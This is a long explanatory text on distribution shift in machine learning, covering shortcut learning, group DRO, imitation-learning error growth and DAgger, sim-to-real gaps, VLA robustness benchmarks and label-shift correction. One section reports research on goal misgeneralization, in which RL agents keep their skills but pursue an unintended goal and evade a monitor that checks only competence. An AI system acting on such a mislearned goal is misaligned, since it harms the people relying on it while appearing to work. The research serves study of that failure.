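The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Copies that scored nearly the same on the ordinary test would typically range from about 15% to 25% accuracy on pixelated images. Choosing the copy with the best ordinary score would not have helped, because that score had little or no correlation with accuracy on damaged images.

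The seed explains only part of the problem. Pixelation cut average accuracy by 56 percentage points, far more than the spread between copies, and every copy did badly. Underspecification matters most when some copies are good enough to use and others are not. A model that detects diabetic eye disease comes closer to that case. Ten copies of it varied more on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test. Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on all four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one.

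If the models tie on ordinary accuracy, engineers can choose the one that does best on a relevant stress test without lowering that accuracy. If the shortcut raises the score, as it did for pneumonia, they have to accept a lower score to remove it.

### Competent at the wrong thing

An agent that learns the wrong rule can carry out a long series of skilful actions that lead to the wrong outcome, whereas a classifier gives wrong labels. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

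Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game. The character starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so going right earned the same reward as going for the coin. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and jumped over the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

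Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but acts as if it had a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. "Goal" here describes the agent's behaviour. If the agent had simply lost its skills, it would get stuck or run into an enemy.

Training produced another wrong goal besides "go right". The agent consisted of two networks, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic gave high values to positions beside the wall at the end of a level, whether or not a coin was visible. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the actor went straight through it all 114 times it got there.

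In another game, agents earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Agents trained with twice as many chests as keys learned to gather keys. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, they went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

The reward was correct in all these games, and the CoinRun agent scores badly on it. The cleaning robot that disables its own vision, by contrast, scores well because its reward was badly chosen. Engineers would notice the CoinRun agent's problem if they could measure the reward during deployment, but they seldom can for a robot on the street.

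Langosco and colleagues argue that a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes, whereas an incompetent one can only cause accidents. Suppose a delivery robot is trained on routes where the customer always waits at a building's main entrance. If it loses its driving skill, it probably stops at a kerb and someone comes to fetch it. If it has learned "go to the main entrance" and the customer is waiting elsewhere, it will cross several roads safely on its way to the wrong place, and a monitor that checks for bad driving won't detect the error. Losing skill can still be worse than having the wrong goal, since a car that loses its skill at speed can kill someone, while an agent that runs past a coin in a game does no harm.

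More varied training often prevents the problem. Randomising the coin's position in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that training with coins spread over the last 20% of a level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But in a maze game, agents trained to find cheese in the top right corner kept using location as a cue until the researchers spread the cheese over quite a large area. In each case the researchers knew what to vary because they had created the ambiguity themselves. Such ambiguity is harder to spot in robots. Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, can learn to ignore the instruction.

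### Training for the worst-off group

If engineers know which shortcut to expect, they can change what training aims for. Ordinary training lowers the average loss, so a small group of examples where the shortcut fails has little influence. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, lowers the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

ordinary training: minimise the sum over groups of share(g) × loss(g)

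group DRO: minimise the largest loss(g)

To do this, the training program gives each group a weight and raises the weights of groups with high losses, so those groups change the model more.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested the method on Waterbirds, a set of images they made by pasting photographed birds onto new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The task is to identify the type of bird, but a model can use the background as a shortcut.

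| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| Equal sampling from every group | 95.1% | 88.0% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% |

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 3.5 points and raised accuracy in the worst group by nearly 28. Whether this is worthwhile depends on Q, the mix of situations in use. If Q contains the same four groups in any other proportions, overall accuracy cannot fall below that of the worst group, so the model trained with group DRO should get at least about 91% right, while the ordinary model could drop to about 64%. Simply sampling every group equally achieved most of the gain on Waterbirds, but on a language task its worst-group accuracy was 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training and 77.7% for group DRO.

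The method also needs strong regularisation, meaning measures that stop a network from fitting its training data perfectly. Without it, a large network can classify every training image correctly. The loss is then close to zero in every group, which leaves almost nothing to improve in the worst one. On a set of celebrity portraits, group DRO with standard settings did no better than ordinary training, with 41.1% accuracy in the worst group. Stronger regularisation and further tuning raised this to 88.9%.

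The larger limitation of group DRO is that someone has to name the groups and label every training example with its group. Sagawa and colleagues found signs that roughly defined groups can be enough. But group DRO could not have helped with the white dogs, because a group with no training images has no loss to reduce. At Mount Sinai, nobody would have thought to label colour-reversed scans as a group before finding them.

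### Do special methods beat ordinary training?

Many researchers have tried to prevent shortcuts without having to identify them first. They train on data from several sources, or domains, and look for patterns that hold in all of them, hoping these will also hold in a new one. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight such methods on DomainBed, a common set of experiments it introduced, which uses seven image collections. Every method used the same networks and got the same amount of tuning. Each experiment held back one domain, such as cartoons, and trained on the others. The study trained 45,900 networks in total.

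Ordinary training on the pooled data averaged 67.0% accuracy in the unseen domains. The special methods averaged between 65.5%, for group DRO, and 67.2%. Carefully tuned ordinary training also beat the best published results on the four collections where the researchers made that comparison.

This doesn't contradict the Waterbirds result, where the groups were defined by the shortcut itself and every group in the test also appeared in the training data. In DomainBed, each group was a domain, and the test domain was absent from the training data.

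In one dataset of handwritten digits, colour predicts the label to a different degree in each domain. Invariant risk minimisation is a method that looks for features that support the same best classifier in every domain. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose models using held-out data from the training domains, this method scored 51.8% on the digits, about the same as ordinary training at 52.0%. When they chose using data from the test domain instead, it scored 70.2% and ordinary training scored 58.5%. So the method could find a better rule, but the researchers could not tell from training-domain data which of its settings had found it. They conclude that every method relies on an assumption about what stays the same, and that nobody can test this assumption in advance.

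### What has changed since 2025

Ordinary training still has this weakness. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025), a survey, describes models as very likely to pick up unreliable cues and miss the features that determine the label. Recent work has mainly clarified when particular remedies help and made wrong goals easier to predict.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies the worst-case idea to agents. Regret is the difference between the reward an agent could have earned in a level and the reward it did earn. Suppose one CoinRun level in 1,000 has its coin away from the end. An agent that always runs right loses at most 0.1% of the average reward, and practical training may never correct such a small loss. But its regret in that one level can be the full 10 points. The paper proves that training for the highest average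 reward can leave goal misgeneralization in place if the optimisation is only approximate, while minimising the worst expected regret cannot. In grid-world experiments, agents trained on randomly varied levels still learned wrong goals. Current regret-based methods were more robust, although they did not always find the policy the theory requires. They also presumably need a level generator that can produce levels that expose the wrong goal.

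Remedies can also interfere with each other. Models are sometimes trained on inputs altered to fool them, which discourages reliance on features that predict the label but that tiny changes can overturn. Earlier research found that this training can make a model rely more on shortcuts. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) shows that it can either increase or reduce that reliance. In the paper's mathematical analysis and experiments on artificial data, one common kind of alteration reduced reliance on a moderately reliable shortcut. When the shortcut was highly reliable, the alteration helped only if the real feature was easy to learn.

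In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) ask whether engineers can predict a wrong goal from an agent's training. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in small mazes, then trained most of them again on another object. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, many with colours or shapes it had never seen. The agents behaved fairly consistently. When the researchers gave each object a single score per agent, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 90% of the pairs not used to calculate them.

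In Brown and Young's mazes, shape usually influenced agents' preferences more than colour did. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in a different maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, so which cue matters more seems to depend on details of the set-up. Preferences from the first round of training often survived the second, even for features that the second round never rewarded. Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history, and it worked for kinds of training that they had not used to fit it. Today's most advanced AI systems also go through several stages of training, but the predictions have so far been tested only in eight-by-eight mazes.

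## Why do robot skills fail when they leave training?

A robot's actions help determine the situations it meets next, so one mistake can lead to others. This matters most in imitation learning, where robots learn from demonstrations. A person steers the robot through a task many times while a computer records the sensor readings and the person's actions. In the simplest version, behaviour cloning, a model is trained to predict the person's action from the sensor reading, much as an image classifier is trained to predict an image's label.

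Suppose the delivery robot learns from a driver who always keeps to the middle of the pavement. It copies the driver well but drifts a few centimetres to the left. No demonstration includes the view from there, so its next action is more likely to be wrong, and it drifts further until it reaches the kerb. Here P covers the situations the driver reached, and Q covers those the robot reaches. The robot's first error therefore starts a distribution shift even though the world hasn't changed.

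### How fast errors add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how bad this can get. Suppose that a task takes T steps and that each step costs between 0 (no harm) and 1 (the worst outcome). Let ε be the share of the expert's situations in which the policy chooses a different action from the expert. Then

extra cost compared with the expert ≤ T² × ε.

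The bound of T² × ε has one factor of T for the number of chances to make a first mistake and another for the number of steps that mistake can spoil. If errors are spread evenly, the chance of a first mistake at any given step is at most ε, and a mistake at step t can spoil the T − t + 1 steps from there to the end. The expected number of spoiled steps is then at most ε × T(T + 1)/2, or about half the bound. The worst case is a policy that errs only on the first step. An average error of ε over T steps then means an error rate of T × ε on that step, and each error can spoil all T steps, so the expected number of spoiled steps can reach T² × ε.

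For a task of T = 100 steps and an error rate of ε = 0.001, the bound is 100² × 0.001 = 10. A robot that copies the expert correctly 99.9% of the time could therefore lose the equivalent of 10 steps out of 100. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the loss would be 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 steps. Doubling the length of the task quadruples the bound but only doubles this smaller loss. The bound is the worst case, and a robot that tends to return to the middle of the pavement will do much better.

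### Corrections where the robot goes wrong

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). Engineers first train a policy on an expert's demonstrations. They then let the policy control the robot, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The engineers add these labels to the earlier data, train a new policy on the combined data and repeat. The data gradually include more of the situations that the robot's own errors lead to, with examples of how to recover from them.

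If a policy errs at rate ε in the situations it reaches itself, its extra cost over T steps is at most u × T × ε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over right afterwards. When the expert can recover at once, u is about 1 and the bound in the example is 0.1 instead of 10. If the wrong action sends the robot off the kerb in front of a lorry, no expert can rescue it, so u can be as large as T, which brings the bound back to 10. The situations the robot reaches may also be harder to learn than the expert's, so ε may be higher. DAgger's formal guarantee adds a constant to the bound and may require a number of rounds roughly proportional to u × T.

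Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a kart-racing game on a track that floats in space. A simple controller received a tiny image and set the steering five times a second. Training on more laps of ordinary demonstrations did not stop the kart from falling off, because the laps were nearly all alike. When DAgger added one lap of corrections per round, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. In a Super Mario game, the policy trained on demonstrations often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the data contained no examples of getting free.

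Corrections also help current models. *DreamVLA* (2026) compares three rounds of DAgger with runs recorded from the expert alone, using a simulated humanoid robot. Success rates on the four tasks were 54%, 60%, 69% and 18% with corrections, and 0%, 54%, 57% and 0% without them. Both versions had 800 runs in total, so the advantage came from where the data were collected.

*FlowDAgger* (2026) reports that ten human corrections raised real robot arms' success at packing a toolbox from 13% to 80%, while ordinary retraining of the whole model reached 63%. Other tasks gained less; success at plugging in a connector rose from 60% to 72% after 20 corrections. The method also needs someone who can take over during the task. In *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026), corrections beat an equal number of extra demonstrations on four tasks, but a person could not take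 over in a task where a robot hand rotates a marker.

Another approach is to lower u by reducing the effect of each mistake. In *Recova* (2026), corrections raised average success from 23.8% to 77.5%, and separate skills for recovering from failures raised it to 87.5%. Recovery helped most with stacking rings and packing a pencil box, where one misplaced item blocks all the remaining steps.

### Is the quadratic bound too pessimistic?

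*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, no method can avoid quadratic growth, even if it can question the expert as it learns. DAgger therefore has no advantage over behaviour cloning in the worst case.

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) found that behaviour cloning can often do better than its reputation suggests. They analysed training with the logarithmic loss, which is −log(p) when the policy gives probability p to the expert's action. If the expert always acts the same way in a given situation and the policy uses one rule for all steps, the number of demonstrations needed grows in proportion to the task length T, not T². Researchers had previously proved this only for methods like DAgger. The analysis assumes that the policy can represent the expert's rule exactly. In a simulated walking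 task and an Atari game, the learned policy fell no further behind the expert as the task grew longer, once the researchers scaled the rewards for length. Foster and colleagues accept that corrections probably help in practice, for reasons that current theory describes poorly.

Robots have a further difficulty because most of their actions are continuous. An AI learning a game can press exactly the same button as the expert, but a learned steering angle will nearly always be slightly off. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that the errors of a smooth, deterministic policy that learns from demonstrations alone can grow exponentially with the number of steps, T, even in a system where disturbances die out on their own. If each step enlarges a deviation by 5%, for example, an error of 1 millimetre becomes 13 centimetres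 after 100 steps.

The proof allows several ways to avoid the problem, and some are already common in robotics. One is action chunking, in which the policy commits to several actions at a time. Another is a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually refining random noise. Both reduced the growth of errors in the team's simulations. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations also avoid the problem, so a driver who sometimes strays from the middle of the pavement and steers back may provide better demonstrations than one who never strays.

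### From simulator to real machine

Trial and error in a simulator needs no expert, because training includes the policy's own mistakes. But the policy learns the simulator's physics. The sim-to-real gap is the performance it loses when it moves to a real machine. Common causes are friction, delays between command and movement, sensor noise, and contact between objects. Contact is especially hard to simulate because the forces between a gripper and a cup change within milliseconds and depend on small details of shape and softness.

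The delivery robot that learned to brake late in its simulator shows how large the effect can be. A robot moving at speed v on a surface with friction coefficient μ needs a distance of v² / (2 × μ × g) to stop, where g is 9.8 m/s². At 2 m/s, that is about 26 cm on dry paving (μ = 0.8) and 102 cm on wet leaves (μ = 0.2). A policy trained only on dry paving, with no delay, learns to brake 26 cm before the kerb. On wet leaves, with a delay of 0.1 seconds, the robot travels 20 cm before the brakes act and stops nearly a metre past the kerb.

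Domain randomisation is meant to prevent this by varying the simulator's settings from run to run. Engineers choose ranges for friction, delay, sensor noise and lighting, then train the policy to perform well on average across those ranges. They hope the real robot's conditions will fall within them.

Training on a wide range of conditions can make a robot too cautious. If it cannot tell wet leaves from dry paving, it has to start braking a metre before every kerb to be safe, about four times the distance needed on dry paving. If slippery runs are rare in training, the robot may instead get the best average result by braking late and occasionally sliding. A policy with memory can avoid some of the excess caution by testing its brakes gently and adapting to the response. Training on a narrower range also reduces caution, but it makes the robot more likely to meet conditions outside that range.

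Robot models trained on randomised scenes can perform about equally well across the kinds of scenes they were trained on. In *RoboSeed*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained six versions of a robot model on a mixture of standard and randomised scenes in a simulator for two-armed robots. Each version's success rate in randomised scenes was within 0.8 percentage points of its rate in standard ones. They did not train a version without randomised scenes, so the experiment does not show whether the added variety lowered success rates.

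A policy can also learn to handle real physics and still depend on the course it trained for. A racing drone, for example, fell behind human pilots when its track was altered, even though the laws of flight were the same. The National Academies committee attributes this to training experience that did not carry over, and notes similar results in car-racing games. Training on many tracks would probably have helped, though it might have made laps on the original one slower.

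Some robots now plan or train in a world model, a simulator that a neural network learns from recorded experience. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Towards Safe World Models*, point out that the recordings may contain many views of a scene but few examples of what a particular action does there. For example, a delivery robot's recordings might include thousands of doorways but no attempt to enter one at full speed. A planner compares actions by their predicted outcomes, so it tends to favour actions whose results the model overestimates. Each prediction also becomes the input for the next, so errors can accumulate before the robot moves. Most of the studies in the survey measure prediction errors or task performance, not how often such gaps cause accidents.

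### Small changes to familiar tasks

The most common test for vision-language-action models is LIBERO, in which a simulated arm does household tasks such as putting groceries in a basket. Leading models succeed in well over 90% of attempts. But *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test tasks are the training tasks with the objects starting in slightly different positions. Several teams have therefore tested models on the same tasks under changed conditions.

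*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change: object layout, camera viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, instruction wording, lighting, background and image noise. Success rates fell from about 95% to below 30% in some conditions. Physical Intelligence's π0 model dropped from 94.2% to 15.8% with a different camera viewpoint and to 6.6% with a different starting pose, but only to 78.5% with new backgrounds. Some changes moved the camera tens of degrees around the scene, although Fei and colleagues call the changes modest. When two changes were combined, one of the stronger models did worse than expected from their separate effects.

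Rewording the instructions had surprisingly little effect, so the team tried deleting them. On one group of tasks, the model OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with no instruction. When the team then asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero because the models tended to carry out the original task. In training, the scene had been enough to predict the task, so the models could rely on it and ignore the instruction.

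Zhou and colleagues found that models could also use object positions as a shortcut. Models that scored above 90% on LIBERO fell to 0% in some conditions. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing, the arm still reached for the place where the bottle usually stood. It made almost the same movement when the instruction was "xxx". A newer model, π0.5, succeeded 38% of the time on one group of tasks with changed positions, while π0 and OpenVLA scored 0%. Fei and colleagues found smaller losses when they changed the object layout, perhaps because they moved the objects a shorter distance.

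### When the hardware drifts

Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-RIG*, left the tasks alone and changed the robot. They varied 11 properties of the set-up, including camera position, calibration, the strength and rate of motor commands, and wear on the gripper pads. Each property had five levels of severity, from everyday drift to a clearly different set-up. They ran 881,500 simulated attempts with nine models. Average success for the eight models that completed every group of tasks was:

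| Change to the hardware | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 93.2% |
| Level 1 | 91.4% |
| Level 2 | 84.5% |
| Level 3 | 76.7% |
| Level 4 | 59.1% |
| Level 5 | 50.9% |

Moving the main camera reduced success the most, cutting it roughly in half at level 3. Training on varied images did not help with faults that left the camera images unchanged. It raised OpenVLA-OFT's success with a twisted camera from 70.1% to 86.7%, but with a miscalibrated arm, success was 66.3% after this training and 67.3% without it. Domain randomisation is similarly limited because it prepares a policy mainly for the things engineers thought to vary.

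Miscalibration barely affected one model, X-VLA, which succeeded in 96.8% of trials compared with 97.6% normally. X-VLA outputs the position the hand should reach, whereas many other models output a small movement from the current position. Cui and colleagues suggest that a fixed target lets the robot keep correcting the remaining error, while errors in small movements can add up. When the camera moved, however, X-VLA's success rate fell to 29.5%.

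In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven models against 22 kinds of disturbance, covering the whole chain from sensors to motors, at three strengths and in 93,800 simulated attempts. The models succeeded in 79–97% of attempts in normal conditions and 40–63% with disturbances. Blocking part of the camera view did the most harm, cutting success to a third of the normal rate on average. Delayed commands cut it to 48% of the normal rate, and dropped commands to 70%.

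Models with similar averages had very different weaknesses. When the instruction contained distracting text, OpenVLA-OFT kept only 0.4% of its normal success rate, while several others kept more than 60%. OpenVLA-OFT had managed some tasks with no instruction, so a model can make little use of an instruction's meaning and still fail when the text looks unfamiliar.

The two hardware studies found different effects from errors in the arm's position readings. Noise in these readings made almost no difference in Cui and colleagues' tests, but noise in the hand-position readings cut models' success rate to 39% of normal in Chen and colleagues' tests. Both teams tested OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, so the choice of models is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The teams may have used different amounts of noise or different software to connect each model to the simulator. Engineers should therefore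 test the complete system rather than rely on a published score for the model.

### What improved by late 2026

Ma and colleagues tested a newer model, ABot-M0, on all 10,030 task variants in LIBERO-Plus. It had trained only on the ordinary LIBERO tasks, yet it succeeded in 80.0% of the variants. The best comparable result in Fei and colleagues' 2025 tests was 69.6%, from OpenVLA-OFT. Fei and colleagues reached 79.5% only by training a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional varied demonstrations.

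| Change | OpenVLA-OFT, 2025 | With varied training, 2025 | ABot-M0, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 56.4% | 92.8% | 65.7% |
| Arm's starting pose | 31.9% | 30.3% | 60.8% |
| Instruction wording | 79.5% | 85.8% | 83.9% |
| Lighting | 88.7% | 94.9% | 94.9% |
| Background | 93.3% | 93.9% | 94.1% |
| Image noise | 75.8% | 89.3% | 90.2% |
| Object layout | 74.2% | 77.6% | 79.1% |
| All variants | 69.6% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

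Progress is clearest with unfamiliar starting poses, where varied training had achieved little. Performance on camera viewpoints improved less than the table suggests, since another 2025 model, π0-FAST, had already reached 65.1% on them. ABot-M0 still scored about 17 percentage points below its 96.75% on the ordinary tasks. Ma and colleagues ran each variant only once, which gives a reliable average but doesn't show whether the model would succeed at the same variant twice.

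### Trials on real robots

The LIBERO results all come from simulation, but trials on real arms showed similar drops. *H-VLA* (2026) reports tests on three tasks, including picking up bottles. With objects in new positions, π0's success rate fell from 83% to 31%, and π0.5 also scored 31%. The paper's new model fell from 93% to 83%. With new scenes or objects, it scored 66%, compared with 50% for π0.5 and 44% for π0.

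*World Pilot* (2026) describes a test on a real robot arm in which every model received the same 100 demonstrations per task and then made 20 attempts in each condition. When objects changed in shape or position, the success rates of ABot-M0, π0.5 and a third rival fell by 25 to 50 percentage points. ABot-M0's fell despite its good result on LIBERO-Plus. The success rate of the team's own model fell by at most 20 points. On the hardest task, fitting a lid to a container, it succeeded in 13 or 14 of 20 attempts under changed conditions, while no rival succeeded in more than 6.

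In both cases the researchers compared their own method with others on tasks they had chosen. The samples are also small. A robot that succeeds in 13 of 20 attempts could have a true success rate from about 43% to 82%. The large drops for existing models are more convincing than the exact ranking, because they appear in separate laboratories and agree with the simulations.

In *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), a model without the paper's additional pre-training often froze when a cube started in a position that its training data covered poorly. On longer tasks with unfamiliar objects or extra steps, it scored 47.5%, compared with 82.5% for the model with that pre-training. It often missed an object or failed to recover from a bad grasp, and then could not complete the rest of the sequence.

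## What happens when the world differs from the data?

A robot's own errors can put it in situations unlike those in its training data. Changes in its surroundings, such as nightfall, a flu outbreak or a move to another country, can do the same. Which remedy might work depends on what has changed.

### Three kinds of shift

Let P(x, y) be the probability that input x and right answer y occur together in the training data. It can be written in two ways:

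P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y given x) = P(y) × P(x given y)

The first version multiplies how often an input occurs by how likely each answer is to be right for that input. The second multiplies how often an answer occurs by how likely that answer is to produce the input.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the distribution of outputs for a given input, P(y given x), does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The images are darker, but the correct label for a pedestrian is still "pedestrian".

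In label shift, the frequency of each label, P(y), changes, but the distribution of inputs for a given label, P(x given y), does not. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical pneumonia detector trained on X-rays from a year in which 0.1% of patients had the disease. The following January, it flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia has become more common, but infected lungs look the same on an X-ray as they did before.

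In concept shift, P(y given x) changes, so the same input has a different correct answer. For example, a car designed for American roads must drive on the left when it arrives in Britain. Hodge and colleagues list the imported car under covariate shift, because the vehicles, weather and road layout also differ. Both descriptions fit, and most moves to a new place probably involve more than one type of shift.

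Confusing the types of shift leads to the wrong correction. Lipton and colleagues consider a model whose only input is whether a patient has a cough. During an epidemic, a cough becomes a much stronger sign of pneumonia. Engineers who assume covariate shift will leave the model's estimated probability of pneumonia for coughing patients unchanged, so it will be too low. Label shift is the more natural assumption when the answer causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms.

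### A good alarm that is usually wrong

Suppose a delivery company has a detector that uses sound to identify worn wheel bearings in its robots. It catches 90% of faults (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 95% of healthy robots (its specificity). Engineers test it in the repair workshop, where 20% of robots have the fault. Out of 1,000 robots, the 200 faulty ones set off 180 alarms and the 800 healthy ones set off 40. So 180 of the 220 alarms, or 82%, are correct.

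The company then uses it on the whole fleet, where only 2% of robots have the fault. Out of 1,000 robots, 20 faulty ones set off 18 alarms and 980 healthy ones set off 49. Now only 18 of 67 alarms are right, or 27%, although the detector works exactly as it did in the workshop. With sensitivity s, specificity c and fault rate r,

share of alarms that are right = s × r / [s × r + (1 − c) × (1 − r)].

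Overall accuracy rises from 94.0% to 94.9%, because the detector does better on healthy robots and there are now more of them, so tracking accuracy alone would not reveal the problem. Mechanics who keep finding nothing wrong may start to ignore the alarms.

Label shift is fairly easy to correct if nothing else has changed. Lipton and colleagues' method estimates the new fault rate without any new labels. If a is the share of robots that set off an alarm, then a = s × r + (1 − c) × (1 − r), and therefore

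r = (a + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

In the fleet, 6.7% of robots set off an alarm, so the estimated fault rate is 0.017 / 0.85 = 2%. When there are more than two possible answers, a table of how often the model confuses each answer with the others replaces s and c. Engineers can then use the estimated fault rate to adjust the model's probabilities. If a model trained at a fault rate of 20% gives a robot a 50% chance of being faulty, the corrected probability in the fleet is about 7.5%.

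The method requires that every possible answer appears in the training data. It also attributes any change in the alarm rate to a change in the fault rate. If street noise lowers the detector's specificity to 93%, the alarm rate rises to 8.7% and the formula gives a fault rate of 4.3%, more than twice the true rate.

### Giving more weight to rare examples

The usual remedy for covariate shift is importance weighting. If p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of input x under P and Q, each example in the old data counts w(x) = q(x)/p(x) times. The weighted average error over P then equals the ordinary average over Q:

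sum of p(x) × [q(x)/p(x)] × error(x) = sum of q(x) × error(x)

Take the delivery robot that moved to a hospital district, where unusual scenes rose from 2% to 20% of the total. Unusual scenes get a weight of 10 and ordinary ones a weight of 0.82. The robot errs in 40% of unusual scenes and 0.5% of ordinary ones, so its weighted error is

0.02 × 10 × 40% + 0.98 × 0.82 × 0.5% = 8.4%.

This matches the model's accuracy of 91.6% in the new district. The calculation needs only the old test images and the new mix of scenes. Engineers can use the same weights in training, so that errors on scenes that will become common count for more.

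Weighting becomes unreliable where p(x) is close to zero. Suppose mobility scooters appear in one test image out of 5,000 but in 20% of the scenes outside a rehabilitation centre. Each scooter image then has a weight of 1,000. A test of 10,000 images contains about two of them, and each one the model gets wrong adds 10 percentage points to the estimated error. The estimate is right on average over many tests, but a single test could easily be 10 points off. By a standard approximation, which divides the number of images by their average squared weight, the 10,000 images give about as precise an estimate as 50 images taken outside the centre. If the old data contain no scooters, weighting cannot estimate the model's error on them.

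The region missing from the training data can be less obvious. In *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, Cortes, Mansour and Mohri simulated training data that formed bell-shaped clouds 0.3 times as wide as those in the target data. Weighted training still gave an error close to 50% with 5,000 examples. When the training clouds were 0.75 times as wide, the model learned fairly quickly. When the training data is narrow, a few points at the edge get enormous weights and largely determine which model training selects.

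All of this assumes that engineers know the weights, but in practice they have to estimate them. *Stratified Learning* (2021) warns that the variance of weighted estimates may rise sharply with the number of input features, and a photograph has many features. In simulations for *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025), ordinary unweighted training sometimes outperformed weighted training even when the true weights were known. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), much of the existing work still assumes that the weights have an upper limit or are known exactly.

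### Can theory limit the damage?

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on the error that does not assume covariate shift. For a task with two possible answers, and leaving out a term for sampling error, it is

error under Q ≤ error under P + ½ × d + λ.

An ordinary test estimates the error under P. The distance d measures how different the two sets of inputs are for the type of model in use. It is twice the largest difference, across all pairs of models of that type, between how often the two models disagree under P and how often they disagree under Q. Engineers can estimate d from unlabelled inputs by training a model to tell old inputs from new ones. The last term, λ, is the best joint error, meaning the lowest sum of the errors under P and Q that any single model of that type can achieve.

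The proof compares the trained model, h, with the model that has the lowest joint error, h*. Under Q, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most ½ × d higher under Q than under P. Under P, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound.

A large λ means that no single model works well in both places. This happens with the imported car if its pictures do not show which country it is in. But measuring λ requires labelled data from the new place, and engineers who have enough of it can measure the error there directly.

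The distance d can make the bound uninformative even with plenty of unlabelled data. If a model can tell old inputs from new ones perfectly, d reaches its maximum of 2, and the bound on error is 100% or more. Chest X-rays come close to this, since a network could tell two hospitals' scans apart more than 99.9% of the time. Yet the pneumonia model kept some of its skill at a third hospital network. The bound is higher because it has to cover the worst case, in which the visible differences between hospitals are exactly the ones that cause the model's errors.

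Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, found that very few papers proposing bounds on a model's error after a distribution shift calculate their values. They calculated four such bounds for neural networks that classified digits and X-rays, under favourable conditions. All four allowed an error above 100% until they used part of the training data to tighten the bounds. Some then became informative, and the tightest that could be estimated from the available data used importance weights. But that bound assumes a pure covariate shift, which they point out no statistical test can verify.

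### Rebuilding a famous test

Because theory guarantees so little, most knowledge about shift comes from measurement. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new ImageNet test set, now known as ImageNetV2, by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave online workers the same labelling instructions. The 10,000 new images should have been about as easy as the old ones, but models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on them. The best model dropped from 83% to 72%.

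The newest models lost slightly less accuracy on the new images than older ones did, and the ranking hardly changed. The newest models should have lost the most if, as was suspected, researchers had spent a decade tuning their models to the old test images. The new accuracy was roughly 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, the models recovered almost all of their original accuracy.

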